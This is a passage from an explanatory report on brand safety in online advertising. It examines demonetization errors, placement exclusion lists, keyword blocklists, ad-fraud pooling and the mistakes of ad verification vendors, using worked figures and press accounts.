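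Well-known brands appeared at similar levels on conspiracy and mainstream videos. If these levels are shares of the ads, like the figure for predatory ads, then a brand's ads ran about one-sixth as often per visit on conspiracy videos as on mainstream ones, which is still too often for a brand that wanted to avoid conspiracy videos altogether.

The researchers had turned off personalized ads, so a real viewer who had visited a brand's website might have seen its ads more often. The Global Disinformation Index's 2026 estimate of what hateful channels earn is a later outside check, but it is unverified.

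### What creators lose

Google's software can mistakenly allow ads on a video that breaks the rules or demonetize one that doesn't. When violations are rare, wrongful demonetizations can easily outnumber missed violations.

Suppose creators submit a million videos, of which 1,000 are unfit for ads. The software catches 99% of the unfit videos and wrongly rejects 1% of the others.

| | Ads allowed | Ads removed |
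|---|---|---|
| Unfit videos | 10 | 990 |
| Acceptable videos | 989,010 | 9,990 |

If each video that keeps its ads gets the same number of ad impressions, the Advertiser Safety Error Rate is about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. This rate doesn't count acceptable videos that lost their ads by mistake, which made up 91% of the 10,980 videos that lost ads. YouTube could reduce the rate to zero by removing ads from every video on the site.

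Appeals can correct such mistakes. A reviewer could restore ads to all 9,990 videos without placing any on an unfit one. But the creator might still lose money if a video gets most of its views in the first few days and the appeal takes a week, because the ads would return after most viewers had already watched.

These numbers are invented. To measure the real rate of wrongful demonetization, researchers would need to know which videos had lost their ads and why, and judge the videos for themselves. YouTube has these records, but Science Feedback found that platforms don't share data on which accounts earn money. Like screenshots of misplaced ads, creators' complaints can show that mistakes happen but not how often.

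The losses from the 2018 thresholds are better documented, although the figures come from YouTube. The company said the change would affect "a significant number of channels." Of these, 99% had earned less than $100 in the past year, and 90% had earned less than $2.50 in the past month. YouTube promised to pay them what they had already earned.

Most of these creators immediately lost only a trivial amount of money, and removing each channel benefited advertisers only slightly. At a CPM of $8, a creator's 55% share comes to $4.40 per thousand ad views, so a channel earning $2.50 a month carried fewer than 600 ads a month. But the owners could no longer earn money from a video that suddenly became popular, at least until they had 1,000 subscribers.

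Creators who lose their ads can look for money elsewhere. Ballard and colleagues found that 53% of the demonetized channels they observed linked to outside funding sources, such as online shops and Patreon, where supporters pay creators directly. This makes demonetization a weaker punishment for a conspiracy theorist with devoted fans. Outside funding probably helps less when YouTube wrongly demonetizes someone whose viewers like the videos but wouldn't pay for them.

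### Performance Max

Performance Max comes closer than Google's ordinary YouTube campaigns to having advertisers control only the goal. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and material such as text, images and video, and Google's software distributes the ads across YouTube, Search, Gmail and other websites and apps. Google introduced Performance Max in October 2020 and opened it to all advertisers in November 2021.

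Google only later added a report showing where Performance Max ads ran, which Nguyen describes in *Google Ads launches placement reports for Performance Max campaigns*. A spokesperson said the company wanted to give advertisers "more transparency and assurance." The report listed impressions for each placement but omitted clicks, and Google tells advertisers to use it for brand safety, not for judging a campaign's performance. An advertiser could see, for example, that 4,000 impressions ran on a dubious website, but not whether they produced any sales, so it couldn't work out what it would lose by excluding the site.

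The report also has several gaps, according to Google's *Find or create placement reports for your Performance Max campaigns*. Google combines impressions from Gmail, its Discover feed of suggested articles, and some YouTube formats into a single category. Some publishers hide their names from advertisers, and their sites appear under one anonymous label. If YouTube deletes a video after an ad has run on it, the entry reads only "Video no longer available." Because YouTube deletes some videos for breaking its rules, an advertiser may be unable to identify the placements that would worry it most.

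Until March 2024, the report also left out search partners, the outside websites that show Google's search ads. Google added them after a study found search ads on pornographic sites and sites under sanctions, the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable reported at the time. As with YouTube in 2017, outsiders found the placements before most of the advertisers paying for them knew where to check.

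Performance Max still gives advertisers less precise control over placements than other campaigns do. In January 2025, Google confirmed that advertisers could not exclude a website or channel from an individual Performance Max campaign. They could exclude it only from their whole account, and the exclusion then applied to every Performance Max campaign in that account. A company that sells both toys and war games would have to apply the exclusions it wants for toys to both products, or advertise them from separate accounts.

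Google's staff gave conflicting answers about whether account-wide placement exclusions applied to Performance Max. One employee, Michael Cloonan, told a customer that they did not, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads API Does Not Currently Support Placement Exclusions For PMax*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Clarifies Docs Around Placement Exclusions After Confusion* (2025) reproduces a correction from his colleague Ginny Marvin, who said that the exclusions did apply, that nothing about them had changed, and that Google was fixing errors in its documentation. Before her correction, advertisers could find out which answer was right only by excluding some sites and checking whether they still appeared in the placement report.

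Performance Max also applies an account's inventory level and other suitability settings. As of May 2026, however, Google's help page listed an exception for Shorts, where Performance Max ads did not follow the advertiser's excluded channels or themes, so a company could still pay for ads on Shorts from a channel it had excluded.

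## Site lists and keyword blocks

The channel exclusions in Google's tools are one example of the rules people write for software that buys ads. Advertisers on the open web mostly use three kinds. An exclusion list names the sites, channels or apps where an advertiser's ads may not run. An inclusion list names the only ones where they may run. A keyword blocklist keeps ads off any page whose text or address contains a listed word.

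All three narrow P, the set of permitted placements in the earlier formula.

| Rule | What the software may buy | A new site | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion list | Everything except the listed sites | Allowed until somebody lists it | Misses bad sites that nobody has noticed |
| Inclusion list | Only the listed sites | Barred until somebody lists it | Shuts out good sites that nobody has checked |
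| Keyword blocklist | Every page without a listed word | Depends on the words on each page | Blocks harmless uses of a word and misses harmful pages without one |

Before the auction, the demand-side platform checks the site in the bid request against the site list and doesn't bid if the site isn't allowed. Vekaria and colleagues note that buyers can also exclude seller IDs, which identify the accounts that receive the money.

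Keyword lists are harder to apply because the bid request doesn't contain the article. An advertiser usually hires a verification vendor, a company that classifies placements, blocks some of them and reports on the rest. The vendor either reads the page beforehand and stops the bid, or checks the page after the advertiser has won the auction and blocks the ad. Blocking after the auction can be expensive for the publisher. In CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2019), a British newspaper publisher says it has had to refund advertisers when too many of their ads were blocked. Publishers can also apply an advertiser's keyword list themselves, as the Financial Times offers to do.

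Responsibility for a keyword list is often unclear. The Drum (2020) reports an argument that advertisers created the long lists. But the editor of PinkNews, a British LGBT news site, told CHEQ that brands are often surprised when he sends them their own lists. He blames whoever administers the lists.

### Sleeping Giants and Breitbart

Breitbart News is a nationalist American website whose former chairman, Steve Bannon, became a senior adviser to Donald Trump. Just after the 2016 election, an anonymous Twitter account called Sleeping Giants began asking people to screenshot ads on Breitbart and question the brands about them, according to The New York Times' *Revealed*. Many brands didn't know their ads were there. The eyewear company Warby Parker said it wouldn't buy ads directly from Breitbart, but automated buying had placed its ads there, according to Digiday's *In response to complaints,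 some brands are pulling ads placed on Breitbart*.

Braun, Coakley and West (2019) interviewed Sleeping Giants activists and described their method in *Activism, Advertising, and Far-Right Media*. A user posts a screenshot of a brand's ad on Breitbart and tags both the brand and Sleeping Giants, often adding some of the site's most inflammatory headlines. If the brand agrees to block Breitbart, Sleeping Giants adds the brand to a public list, which had more than 4,200 names by 2019. The activists called this "an information campaign, not a shame campaign," although they posted the information where the brands' customers could see it.

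In a leaked memo reported by Fortune (2017), an Australian agency owned by the advertising group Omnicom told staff that many clients did not want their ads on Breitbart. According to eMarketer's *Here's One Way to Measure Ad Boycott Pressures*, many ad buyers asked their demand-side platforms to block sites.

By some estimates, Breitbart lost 90% of its advertisers in two months, but the activists dispute this. Even if the figure is right, Breitbart may have lost less than 90% of its ad revenue, because the remaining advertisers could buy the space. It also had private investors and could survive without much advertising. The 4,200 companies listed had said they would block the site, but they may not all have done so. Breitbart's lawyers accused the campaign of using bots to trigger ads and photograph them, according to Columbia Journalism Review. X later made a similar complaint about Media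 Matters' screenshots.

Exclusion lists also take a lot of work. Sleeping Giants needed thousands of companies to exclude Breitbart individually, and new advertisers would start without the exclusion. European advertisers often hadn't blocked the site because they hadn't expected it to have readers in their countries. Adapt Worldwide, a marketing agency, warned clients that their ads could still reach Breitbart through Google's ad network even after they had excluded Breitbart.com.

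In 2022, Vekaria and colleagues checked 669 misinformation sites for ads and found that Breitbart had ads from the most brands, including Forbes and GoDaddy. The site could still attract a wide range of advertisers after more than five years of campaigning to keep them away. Those companies may never have promised to avoid Breitbart, so the finding isn't evidence that any of them broke a promise.

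The French branch of Sleeping Giants also inspected the code of Boulevard Voltaire, a far-right French site, to identify the companies that supplied its ads. When a supplier drops a site, all of that supplier's advertisers are protected, including those that have never heard of the site. The campaign led Boulevard Voltaire to stop selling ads for a time. The activists also found that the site had been using visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, apparently to replace the lost revenue.

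### JPMorgan Chase's 5,000 sites

The American bank JPMorgan Chase switched to an inclusion list. In late February 2017, according to Talking Biz News, the New York Times reporter Sapna Maheshwari found an ad for the bank's private banking service among clickbait links and sent a screenshot to Kristin Lemkau, the bank's marketing chief. The Ladders identifies the website where the ad appeared as "Hillary 4 Prison."

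The bank then examined where its ads had run over 30 days. WARC, summarizing the Times' report, gives the results:

| Stage | Sites |
|---|---|
| Sites with the bank's ads | About 400,000 |
| Sites where an ad led to any activity beyond an impression | About 12,000 |
| Sites left after a person had looked at each one | About 5,000 |

The Ladders adds that the person was an intern. Checking 12,000 sites at one minute each would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. Checking all 400,000 would take more than three years, so the bank needed to shorten the list first.

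The counts come from the bank, but Digiday's *After cutting back site list in March* reports similar data from two ad-tracking firms. MediaRadar found that the number of sites with Chase ads fell sharply in March and April, and Pathmatics' data showed a similar trend.

The intern rejected about 7,000 of the 12,000 sites, or 58%. People had responded to the bank's ads on these sites, so a response was a poor guide to whether the bank would want to advertise on a site. The rejected sites failed to meet the bank's requirements, but they weren't necessarily all offensive.

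The bank removed far more sites, about 388,000, without anyone looking at them. Many of these may have been perfectly good sites with too few ads to produce a click. Suppose, hypothetically, that every site showed 30 Chase ads a month and that one ad in 1,000 led to a click. The chance that a site would record no clicks in a month is:

**0.999³⁰ ≈ 97%**

Among 400,000 identical sites, about 12,000 would record a click by luck alone. Real sites differ, and the 12,000 that did record a click probably included most of the large ones. But one month of data is weak evidence of whether a small site is worth keeping.

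### Did the shorter list work as well?

Lemkau told the Times that the bank's results had not got worse, although she spoke only a few days after the change. TriplePundit (2017) reported that the bank also said its online visibility and the cost of impressions had hardly changed.

Part of this result is unsurprising, because the bank's ads had drawn no recorded responses on the 388,000 sites it dropped first, so removing those sites could hardly lower the total. Removing the 7,000 sites the intern rejected was a better test, since ads there had drawn some responses. But the bank didn't say how many, and the remaining sites may have made up the difference once they received more of the budget.

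A comparison of the weeks before and after also can't separate the shorter list from everything else that changed. The bank had stopped buying ads on YouTube at about the same time, and stayed away for six months, according to Digiday's *‘It’s certainly never going to end’*. A better test would use the short list in some randomly chosen cities and the full list in the others, with the same budget per person. The effect of the list would then be:

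**(after − before, short list) − (after − before, full list)**

Suppose both groups of cities start with 1,000 account applications a week. If the short-list cities stay at 1,000 while the others rise to 1,100, the bank would see no decline in the short-list cities, even though the list would be reducing applications there by 100 a week. If applications in the other cities had fallen instead, a steady 1,000 would mean that the list had increased applications.

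Lemkau's figures rule out an immediate collapse, which suggests that most of the 400,000 sites weren't essential. Ken Van Every of the buying platform DataXu told Digiday that the most popular sites have vastly more traffic than the obscure ones. A list of 5,000 sites can therefore cover a large share of what people read.

The list grew from 5,000 sites to about 10,000 within six months. Van Every thought the bank was probably responding to requests from publishers it had left out. Small publishers are at a disadvantage because a bank is less likely to have heard of them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, sells itself as a solution. It offers advertisers lists of thousands of sites, including ones for minority audiences, according to Nieman Lab's *The year advertisers stop boycotting news* (2021), which was written by a colleague of NewsGuard's staff. An advertiser that uses a ready-made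 list doesn't have to vet the sites itself, but it depends on someone else's judgment.

The bank's list of websites also didn't help with YouTube, where all the videos are on one site. Before it resumed advertising there, the bank built its own tool to grade YouTube channels.

### How an ad can run on the wrong site when the list is right

A site list works only if the bid request identifies the right site. Fraudulent publishers used to put a respectable newspaper's address in their requests, a trick known as domain spoofing, and buyers had no standard way to check. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, introduced a public file called ads.txt in 2017 to deal with this.

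A publisher posts an ads.txt file on its website. The file lists the exchanges that may sell the publisher's ad space, the publisher's seller ID at each one, and whether the seller is direct or a reseller. If a fraudster offers ad space under a newspaper's address with his own seller ID, the ID won't be in the newspaper's file and the buyer can reject the request. If he uses the newspaper's ID instead, the newspaper gets the money.

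Exchanges publish a companion file, sellers.json, which lists the accounts they pay. Each entry should give the seller's ID, name and web address, and show whether the seller is a publisher, an intermediary or both. An exchange may mark a seller as confidential. When several companies resell the same impression, the bid request should list them all in order so the buyer can check the whole chain.

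A weakness of these checks is that different websites can share a seller ID, which the industry calls pooling. A company with several newspapers may run them all through one account, and intermediaries pool many small publishers that can't get accounts at the big exchanges. When the sites are unrelated, this is called "dark pooling."

In an example based on one from Vekaria and colleagues, a decent sports site and a fake news site both sell through the same intermediary, under the ID A2:

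1. The fake site sends a bid request with the sports site's address and the ID A2.
2. The buyer looks at the sports site's ads.txt file and finds A2 there.
3. The buyer looks at the exchange's sellers.json file and finds A2 there too.
4. The buyer wins the auction and pays, and the intermediary passes a share to the fake site.

The ad runs on the fake site even if the advertiser has correctly excluded that site and approved the sports site.

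A dubious site can benefit from pooling even when it gives its real address. It can list the shared account, A2, in its own ads.txt file, and the buyer may then assume that the exchange has vetted the site. The buyer could require the address to match the account's registered owner, but this would also block a newspaper company that runs its sister titles through one account.

### What the 2022 study found

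Vekaria and colleagues collected these files in February 2022. They compared 251 misinformation sites with 251 other sites of similar popularity and checked whether the exchanges' files contained the seller IDs that each site claimed. They found false IDs in the ads.txt files of 83% of the misinformation sites and 65% of the other sites. A buyer who rejected every site with false IDs would therefore also reject most of the ordinary sites.

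Across a much larger group of websites, the researchers found about 79,000 seller IDs that more than one site claimed to use. About 8,700 of these pools included a misinformation site. These figures alone don't prove that the sites sold ads together, because a site can list any seller ID in its own file.

To find firmer evidence, the researchers loaded all 669 misinformation sites twice and looked for seller IDs in the ad traffic. They confirmed 297 pools in use, across 38 exchanges. The sites had different owners in 203 pools and the same owner in 15, and the researchers couldn't determine ownership in the rest. Google had issued the IDs for 120 of the pools, which served 127 misinformation sites. Some of these pools belonged to a Google program that lets partner companies manage ads for many publishers through one account. It is unclear whether Google or its partners were supposed to vet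 those publishers.

More than half of the misinformation sites in dark pools carried ads from well-known brands, compared with less than a third of those outside them. Pooling may have caused some of this gap, but sites that join pools may also have more visitors and more ad space to sell.

The researchers wrote to 55 companies whose ads they had found on misinformation sites, and 11 replied. Eight said they hadn't known about the ads and hadn't meant to place them. Four were using a brand safety service that had failed to keep their ads off the sites. One of these companies checked its records, found that the misinformation site wasn't in them, and suspected dark pooling. Reading the placement report more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the report listed the wrong sites.

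Bid requests are supposed to list the chain of sellers, but the researchers found that fewer than a quarter did. That share may have risen since then.

### Keywords and the news

A keyword list requires no knowledge of the site, so it can screen a page that went up a minute ago. This advantage over site lists probably explains some of the method's popularity. But words have several meanings, so a keyword list can also block harmless pages.

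CHEQ's *How Keyword Blacklists Are Killing Reach and Monetization* (2019) gives dozens of examples of articles that failed keyword checks. CHEQ had a reason to look for them, because it sells software that competes with keyword lists. An article about the New York music festival Woodstock failed because it reported that the festival's backer had declared the event "dead." A 1,700-word sports story failed because it mentioned an ankle injury. The publisher Hearst said that articles about Meghan Markle often failed because "Duchess of Sussex" contains the word "sex."

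Many blocked keywords made sense when they were added. After the 2017 Manchester bombing, an advertiser might well have wanted to avoid the city's name for a few weeks. But two years later, Hearst was still losing ads on articles that mentioned Manchester. In July 2019, one verification vendor had 562 clients whose lists included terms such as "Las Vegas," "Westminster" and "Ariana Grande," all left over from attacks and other incidents.

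Few people have a reason to remove words from a blocklist. An employee who deletes "Manchester" gets little credit if the campaign reaches a few more readers, and may be blamed if an ad appears beside news of another bombing. Media buyers call this the "I just don't want to get fired approach," according to Digiday's *Publishers are turning to AI-powered mathmen, but can it trump political machinations?*

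Publishers can't easily correct the lists because they often can't see them. Kelly Facer of Sightline Media, which publishes military and history sites, said advertisers wouldn't tell her whether they were using a keyword list when she asked. Outside researchers have the same difficulty. Adalytics' *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers* originally described data that looked like advertisers' keyword lists, until the verification vendor Integral Ad Science (IAS) said the data were something else.

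These errors affect some publishers more than others. CHEQ tested 30 neutral or positive articles from two LGBT publications, PinkNews and The Advocate, and its list blocked 22 of them (73%). The sample is small, but the list clearly blocked so many because it included words such as "lesbian" and "bisexual," which these publications can hardly avoid. Digiday's *‘Time to put their money where their mouth is’* reports that publishers for Black and other minority audiences are also affected more than most.

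Keyword lists also let harmful pages through. *Beautiful Nasheed*, the title of the pro-Isis video with the Mercedes ad, contains no obviously violent word.

### The Reuters test

In 2025, IAS and Reuters tested how many acceptable pages a keyword list would block. They took pages on the Reuters website that IAS's newer software, which analyzes the whole text, had approved for ads, and checked them against a typical keyword list. AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories* reports that the list would have blocked 54% of the suitable news pages.

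This doesn't mean that Reuters would lose 54% of its ad impressions, because some pages get far more readers than others. If page i carries vᵢ impressions, and bᵢ is 1 for a flagged page and 0 for any other, the flagged share of impressions is:

**Σ vᵢbᵢ ÷ Σ vᵢ**

Suppose a site has 100 pages and the list flags 54 of them. If the flagged pages carry 1,000 impressions each and the others 5,000, the list affects 19% of impressions. If the impression counts are reversed, it affects 85%.

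In IAS's figures for the lifestyle section, the list flagged only 4.27% of suitable pages, but those pages accounted for 13.5% of the section's impressions. One was a story about the filming of *The Devil Wears Prada 2*, which had the word "shot" in its address. IAS didn't give the share of impressions for news, but keyword lists do flag popular news stories. CHEQ's list flagged 91 of The New York Times' 100 most-read articles of 2019, some of them rightly.

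Even the share of impressions wouldn't equal the revenue lost, because the test involved no actual campaigns and a flagged page loses only the advertisers that use such a list. Others can still buy the space, perhaps at a lower price.

IAS and Reuters also disagree about how common the lists are. Srishti Gupta, the chief product officer of IAS, said keywords alone block 0.25% of the impressions that go through its platform. Phil Andraos, who runs Reuters' digital business, said most advertisers seem to use extensive lists. They could both be right, because the 0.25% covers all kinds of sites and leaves out impressions that another rule would also have blocked. The figure may also leave out auctions that advertisers skipped because of a keyword.

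Both companies wanted to discourage keyword blocking, and IAS sells the software used to classify pages as suitable. An independent panel might have approved fewer pages. But IAS was also criticizing one of its own products, since it offers keyword blocking to its clients.

### Where the $2.8 billion estimate comes from

To support his case, Andraos cited an estimate that keyword blocking cost US publishers $2.8 billion in 2019. AdExchanger attributes the estimate to the marketing group Stagwell, but it comes from a report on the economic cost of keyword lists that CHEQ commissioned and produced with the University of Baltimore's business school. When the report came out, Digiday wrote that publishers could be losing "as much as" $2.8 billion, but its later article on minority publishers stated the loss as a fact.

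CHEQ says it started with the $12 billion that advertisers spent on US online news. It estimated that 80% of ads on premium news sites were subject to keyword lists, that 40% of the space was safe, and that the lists wrongly blocked 57% of the safe articles. Multiplying these together gives:

**$12 billion × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ $2.2 billion**

That is $600 million less than the published figure. CHEQ doesn't explain the gap. Leaving out the 80% would give $2.7 billion, so somebody may have skipped that step. A similar gap appears in all four countries that CHEQ covered, not only the United States. The published loss in each is 22 to 23% of online news advertising, but the three percentages multiply to 18%.

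The inputs are less reliable than the arithmetic. The 57% comes from CHEQ's earlier study, which ran a single list of 2,000 words against 225 neutral or positive articles from July 18, 2019, 15 from each of 15 news sites. The share blocked ranged from 27% on one site to 73% on others, and a different day or list could have given a quite different average. An executive at Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, told CHEQ that a standard list blocks up to 20% of its site's content, though he was counting all articles, not just the safe ones.

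CHEQ then treated a share of articles as a share of revenue, which is the same mistake as reading Reuters' 54% as a share of impressions. Of the $12 billion, $6.6 billion was advertising in online consumer magazines. The calculation also assumes that a blocked article earns nothing, but another advertiser may buy the space, or the first may spend the money on a different article on the same site.

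Keyword lists probably cost publishers a lot of money. Some executives told CHEQ they lose 10 to 30% of the revenue from a single campaign, although they may have been thinking of their worst campaigns. The $2.8 billion figure adds little to this evidence and is not reliable enough to use as a measurement.

CHEQ applied a similar method to the pandemic in an updated edition of *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2020). It assumed that a third of news page views were about COVID-19 and that keyword lists blocked ads in 80% of those cases. With US online news advertising at $1 billion a month, publishers would have lost about $1.3 billion from February to June 2020. But CHEQ also estimated that only around 60% of the blocked stories were safe for most advertisers, so mistaken blocking accounted for about $800 million of its estimated loss. The rest came from stories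 that many advertisers would have wanted to avoid anyway.

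## Verification vendors and their errors

Verification vendors sell software that analyzes the whole page, so it should be able to distinguish an article about a shooting from one about a film shoot, which a keyword list can't do. The two largest vendors are DoubleVerify and IAS, the company that tested keyword lists with Reuters. According to DoubleVerify's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), the company analyzes nearly 10 trillion ad transactions a year, so people can check only a tiny share of its ratings.

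### What the vendors sell

A verification vendor's basic product is page classification. Smith and colleagues explain that the vendor collects a page's text and details such as its title, and software then rates the page's risk in categories such as violence, drugs and hate speech. The vendor stores the ratings on its servers.

A pre-bid filter uses these stored ratings. When an exchange offers an impression, the demand-side platform compares the page's rating with the advertiser's limits and doesn't bid if the page fails. Some buying platforms don't support such filters, and an advertiser may use one for only part of a campaign.

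After the auction, a post-bid check can block the ad or just record where it ran. The vendor then reports to the advertiser how many ads ran on pages the vendor rated safe.

| Service | What it works from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The page's text and title when the vendor collected them | Pages the vendor hasn't collected, and later changes |
| Pre-bid filter | The address in the bid request and the stored rating | Pages with a false address or no rating |
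| Post-bid check | The page where the ad loads | Harmful content that the classifier rates as safe |
| Report | The ratings of pages where ads ran | The same content |

Publishers can buy ratings too. As an article loads, code on the page requests a rating from the vendor and passes it to Google's ad server, where it can affect which ad appears. These ratings travel through the reader's browser, so outsiders can see them, unlike the ratings that vendors send directly to demand-side platforms.

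### Rating a page and rating a site

According to its *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025), DoubleVerify classifies a page only after the page has carried a certain number of ads, because rating every address on the internet isn't feasible. Advertisers can refuse to advertise on unrated pages, and the company says that most users of its main pre-bid product do. But these advertisers may also miss good articles that DoubleVerify hasn't rated yet.

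A vendor can cover unrated pages by rating the whole site. This works well enough for a pornographic site, where the pages are much alike, but badly for Fandom, which has 50 million pages, mostly written by fans of games, films and television. Fandom told Digiday in 2024 that less than 0.08% of its content had been flagged as inappropriate, mostly by mistake. That could still be nearly 40,000 pages. If a vendor rates the site as safe, ads can run on all of them, and if it rates the site as unsafe, advertisers lose more than 49.9 million other pages.

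DoubleVerify's *Upholding Accuracy* (2024) says that advertisers can also override the company's ratings by putting a publisher such as Fandom on an exceptions list, and their ads will then run there regardless of how DoubleVerify has classified the content.

### Inside closed platforms

Vendors have less access to social media than to the open web. Reddit, for example, doesn't let outside companies run their code on its pages, according to AdExchanger's *Adalytics Report Challenges Verifiers And Pubs That Claim 100% Brand-Safe Media*. Vendors presumably have to rely on what Reddit sends them. DoubleVerify and IAS have nonetheless been signing deals to sell brand safety services on Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and Meta's platforms.

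On Facebook and Instagram, DoubleVerify at first measured ads only after they had run. In February 2025 it added a way for advertisers to avoid content before their ads run. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Expands Content Monitoring After Report Cites Tech* describes the software, which analyzes images, sound, speech and text, picks out important scenes from short videos, and updates hourly what the advertiser avoids. A post that spreads quickly could still carry many ads before the next update.

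Outside researchers have even less information. AdExchanger points out that Reddit has far more unsuitable content than Fandom, but researchers can't examine ads on Reddit in the same way. The open web may look worse than social media partly because its failures are easier to find.

### How a good filter can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a vendor checks a billion impressions, a million of which would appear beside harmful content. Its classifier catches 95% of that million and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

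| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950,000 | 19,980,000 | 20,930,000 |
| Delivered | 50,000 | 979,020,000 | 979,070,000 |

Fewer than 5% of the blocks are correct. As in the earlier example of YouTube's demonetized videos, wrongful blocks outnumber correct ones because harmful content is so rare. In general:

**share of blocks that are correct = hs ÷ [hs + (1 − h)f]**

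Here h is the share of impressions that are harmful, s is the share of harmful impressions that the classifier catches, and f is the share of acceptable impressions that it wrongly blocks. In this example, f would have to fall from 2% to about 0.095% for half of the blocks to be correct.

The vendor could still truthfully claim that more than 99.99% of the delivered ads ran beside acceptable content, though the figure would have been 99.9% without a filter. A better description is that the filter cut harmful impressions from a million to 50,000 and blocked about 21 acceptable impressions for each harmful one it stopped.

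### Why the report misses the same errors

Now suppose that the vendor uses the same ratings to write the advertiser's report. The filter has already blocked everything that the classifier rated as harmful, so all the delivered impressions have a safe rating, including the 50,000 that are harmful. The report therefore gives this result:

**impressions rated safe ÷ impressions delivered = 979,070,000 ÷ 979,070,000 = 100%**

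The report would also show 100% if the classifier caught only half of the harmful impressions, or none. It would show a lower figure if the advertiser had switched off the filter for part of the campaign, or if the post-bid check had information the filter lacked, such as the page's full address. But it can't reveal a page that the classifier misjudges both times.

A second classifier would find some of the 50,000 harmful impressions that the first one missed. If it also caught 95% of harmful impressions, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would find 47,500 of them. But if it also wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable impressions, it would flag about 19.6 million, and someone would have to sort through them. Checking delivered impressions at random would be slow too. Only about one in 19,600 is harmful, so a person would need to look at almost 59,000 to have a 95% chance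 of finding at least one.

An advertiser could at least search page addresses for obvious slurs if it had a list of every page that carried its ads. IAS says it gives its brand suitability customers page-level reports by default, but these cover only content it has labeled unsafe or unsuitable. The reports can help an advertiser find pages that IAS flagged by mistake, but not harmful pages that IAS rated as safe.

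### The Fandom pages, August 2024

In 2024 a multinational brand's agency, demand-side platform and verification vendor all told it that its campaigns were 100% brand safe. The brand's head of global media asked the research firm Adalytics to check. Adalytics reported in *"AI" brand safety technology* that the brand's ads had run on pages with crude sexual titles, even though it was paying for a pre-bid filter, a post-bid check and keyword blocking.

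Adalytics then looked for more examples. Marketers from several large companies chose pages, mostly on Fandom, where they wouldn't want to advertise, and Adalytics recorded ads for hundreds of major brands on such pages. An IKEA ad appeared on a page whose title called for the lynching of Black people, and the ad's code referred to a charge for DoubleVerify's brand safety service. A Grammarly ad appeared on a page that repeated a racial slur 5,861 times, and the ad's code referred to a charge for IAS's brand safety service.

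The vendors had enough information to recognize pages like these. Before any auction, code from both companies received the full addresses of the pages Adalytics examined. IAS's ratings were visible, and it gave two pages with racial slurs in their titles its lowest risk level in all seven categories, including hate speech and offensive language. IAS rated another page on the site as high risk for adult content, so its software was evidently rating individual pages and getting some badly wrong.

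IAS also flagged harmless articles, rating a CNN article about a space capsule as high risk for adult content and an article about pumpkin spice lattes as medium risk for alcohol.

These examples can't show how often either mistake happens. Adalytics picked the Fandom pages because marketers objected to them, and it said such placements might be a small percentage of a vendor's business. Some of the pages were encyclopedia entries about sexual or violent subjects, which certain advertisers would accept. Fandom told Digiday that its moderation systems monitored active wikis and had missed content on one that few people visited.

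DoubleVerify called the results "entirely manufactured" and said that its own preliminary analysis had found no classification errors in the content it had seen. It made several technical objections in its August 2024 reply:

- An advertiser may have chosen to monitor placements without blocking any. DoubleVerify said that one of the brands Adalytics named had done this for most of its campaigns.
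- An exceptions list may have allowed the ads.
- The DoubleVerify code in the screenshots it received belonged to its service for publishers, so it didn't show that the advertiser was a customer.

The first two objections could explain many of the placements, and Adalytics had no access to the advertisers' settings. The third is weaker because some ads also contained references to brand safety charges, and code for a publisher wouldn't explain those. None of the objections explains why IAS gave its lowest risk ratings to pages with slurs in their titles.

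AdExchanger found further support for Adalytics' account. It reproduced some of the placements in a private browser window and saw ads for milk and packaged lunches. It also spoke to half a dozen buyers and marketers who seriously doubted the vendors' ratings, although DoubleVerify had said no customer had complained about the accuracy of its categories.

Before the study came out, Digiday asked both companies whether they analyzed individual pages and did so in real time. Neither answered directly, according to Digiday's *AI Briefing*. Rocky Moss, who runs the website-quality research company DeepSee.io, said that any such system will make mistakes in both directions. He thought it would be dishonest to sell one without telling customers this. AdExchanger reports that both vendors had promoted their services as delivering 100% suitable placements.

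### Ads on sites with abuse material, February 2025

Adalytics found the next case by accident. While studying how US government ads reached bots, it came across an archived page with an ad beside what appeared to be child sexual abuse material, and it reported the page to the authorities. Marketing Brew's *Legislators ask DoubleVerify, IAS for answers after new report* (2025) says the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed that it had received several reports from an Adalytics researcher and had issued takedown notices for two items it judged to be abuse material.

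The material was on two websites that hosted user-uploaded content. Adalytics said that ads for the US Department of Homeland Security and companies including PepsiCo, Mars and Domino's had appeared next to explicit content there. Some of this content was adult pornography. DoubleVerify replied that nothing in the study explicitly showed one of its clients' ads beside child abuse material.

Adalytics' evidence came from pages that an automated web scanner had recorded between 2021 and 2023, according to AdExchanger's *Lawmakers Demand Answers From Ad Tech Vendors Allegedly Monetizing CSAM*. Adalytics hadn't set up these visits, which made it harder to accuse the company of manufacturing the results. But the archive wasn't a random sample of people's browsing, and the ads had gone to a bot. Under industry rules, advertisers shouldn't pay for such ads, so the archive alone couldn't show how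 much money the sites had received.

Advertisers' own records are better evidence. AdExchanger spoke to five marketers, buyers and consultants who had searched their records. One marketer and one agency buyer confirmed that their ads had run on the sites in 2022 and 2023, sometimes beside graphic content. DoubleVerify or IAS had marked all of these impressions as safe or suitable.

Several media buyers also told Digiday that their reports had labeled the sites "100% brand safe" (*Amazon, Google and verification vendors among ad tech cohort under fire*). At one agency, the pre-bid filter had covered only 75% of the impressions on the sites, which could explain how some of the ads got through. But the post-bid check had covered all of the impressions, so the gap in the filter can't explain the ratings in the report.

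Some of those ratings may have been correct for the particular page. DoubleVerify said the vast majority of its clients' ads on one of the sites had run beside neutral content, but those ads still helped fund the site.

The buyers who spoke to AdExchanger thought most of the ads had come through Amazon's and Google's buying tools. They could check this only partly, because those companies shared less detailed records than independent platforms did. One buyer confirmed that the ads it bought through The Trade Desk, an independent platform, had not run on either site. Reports on Amazon's automated Performance+ campaigns listed the website where an ad ran but not the page.

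### The senators' letters and the replies

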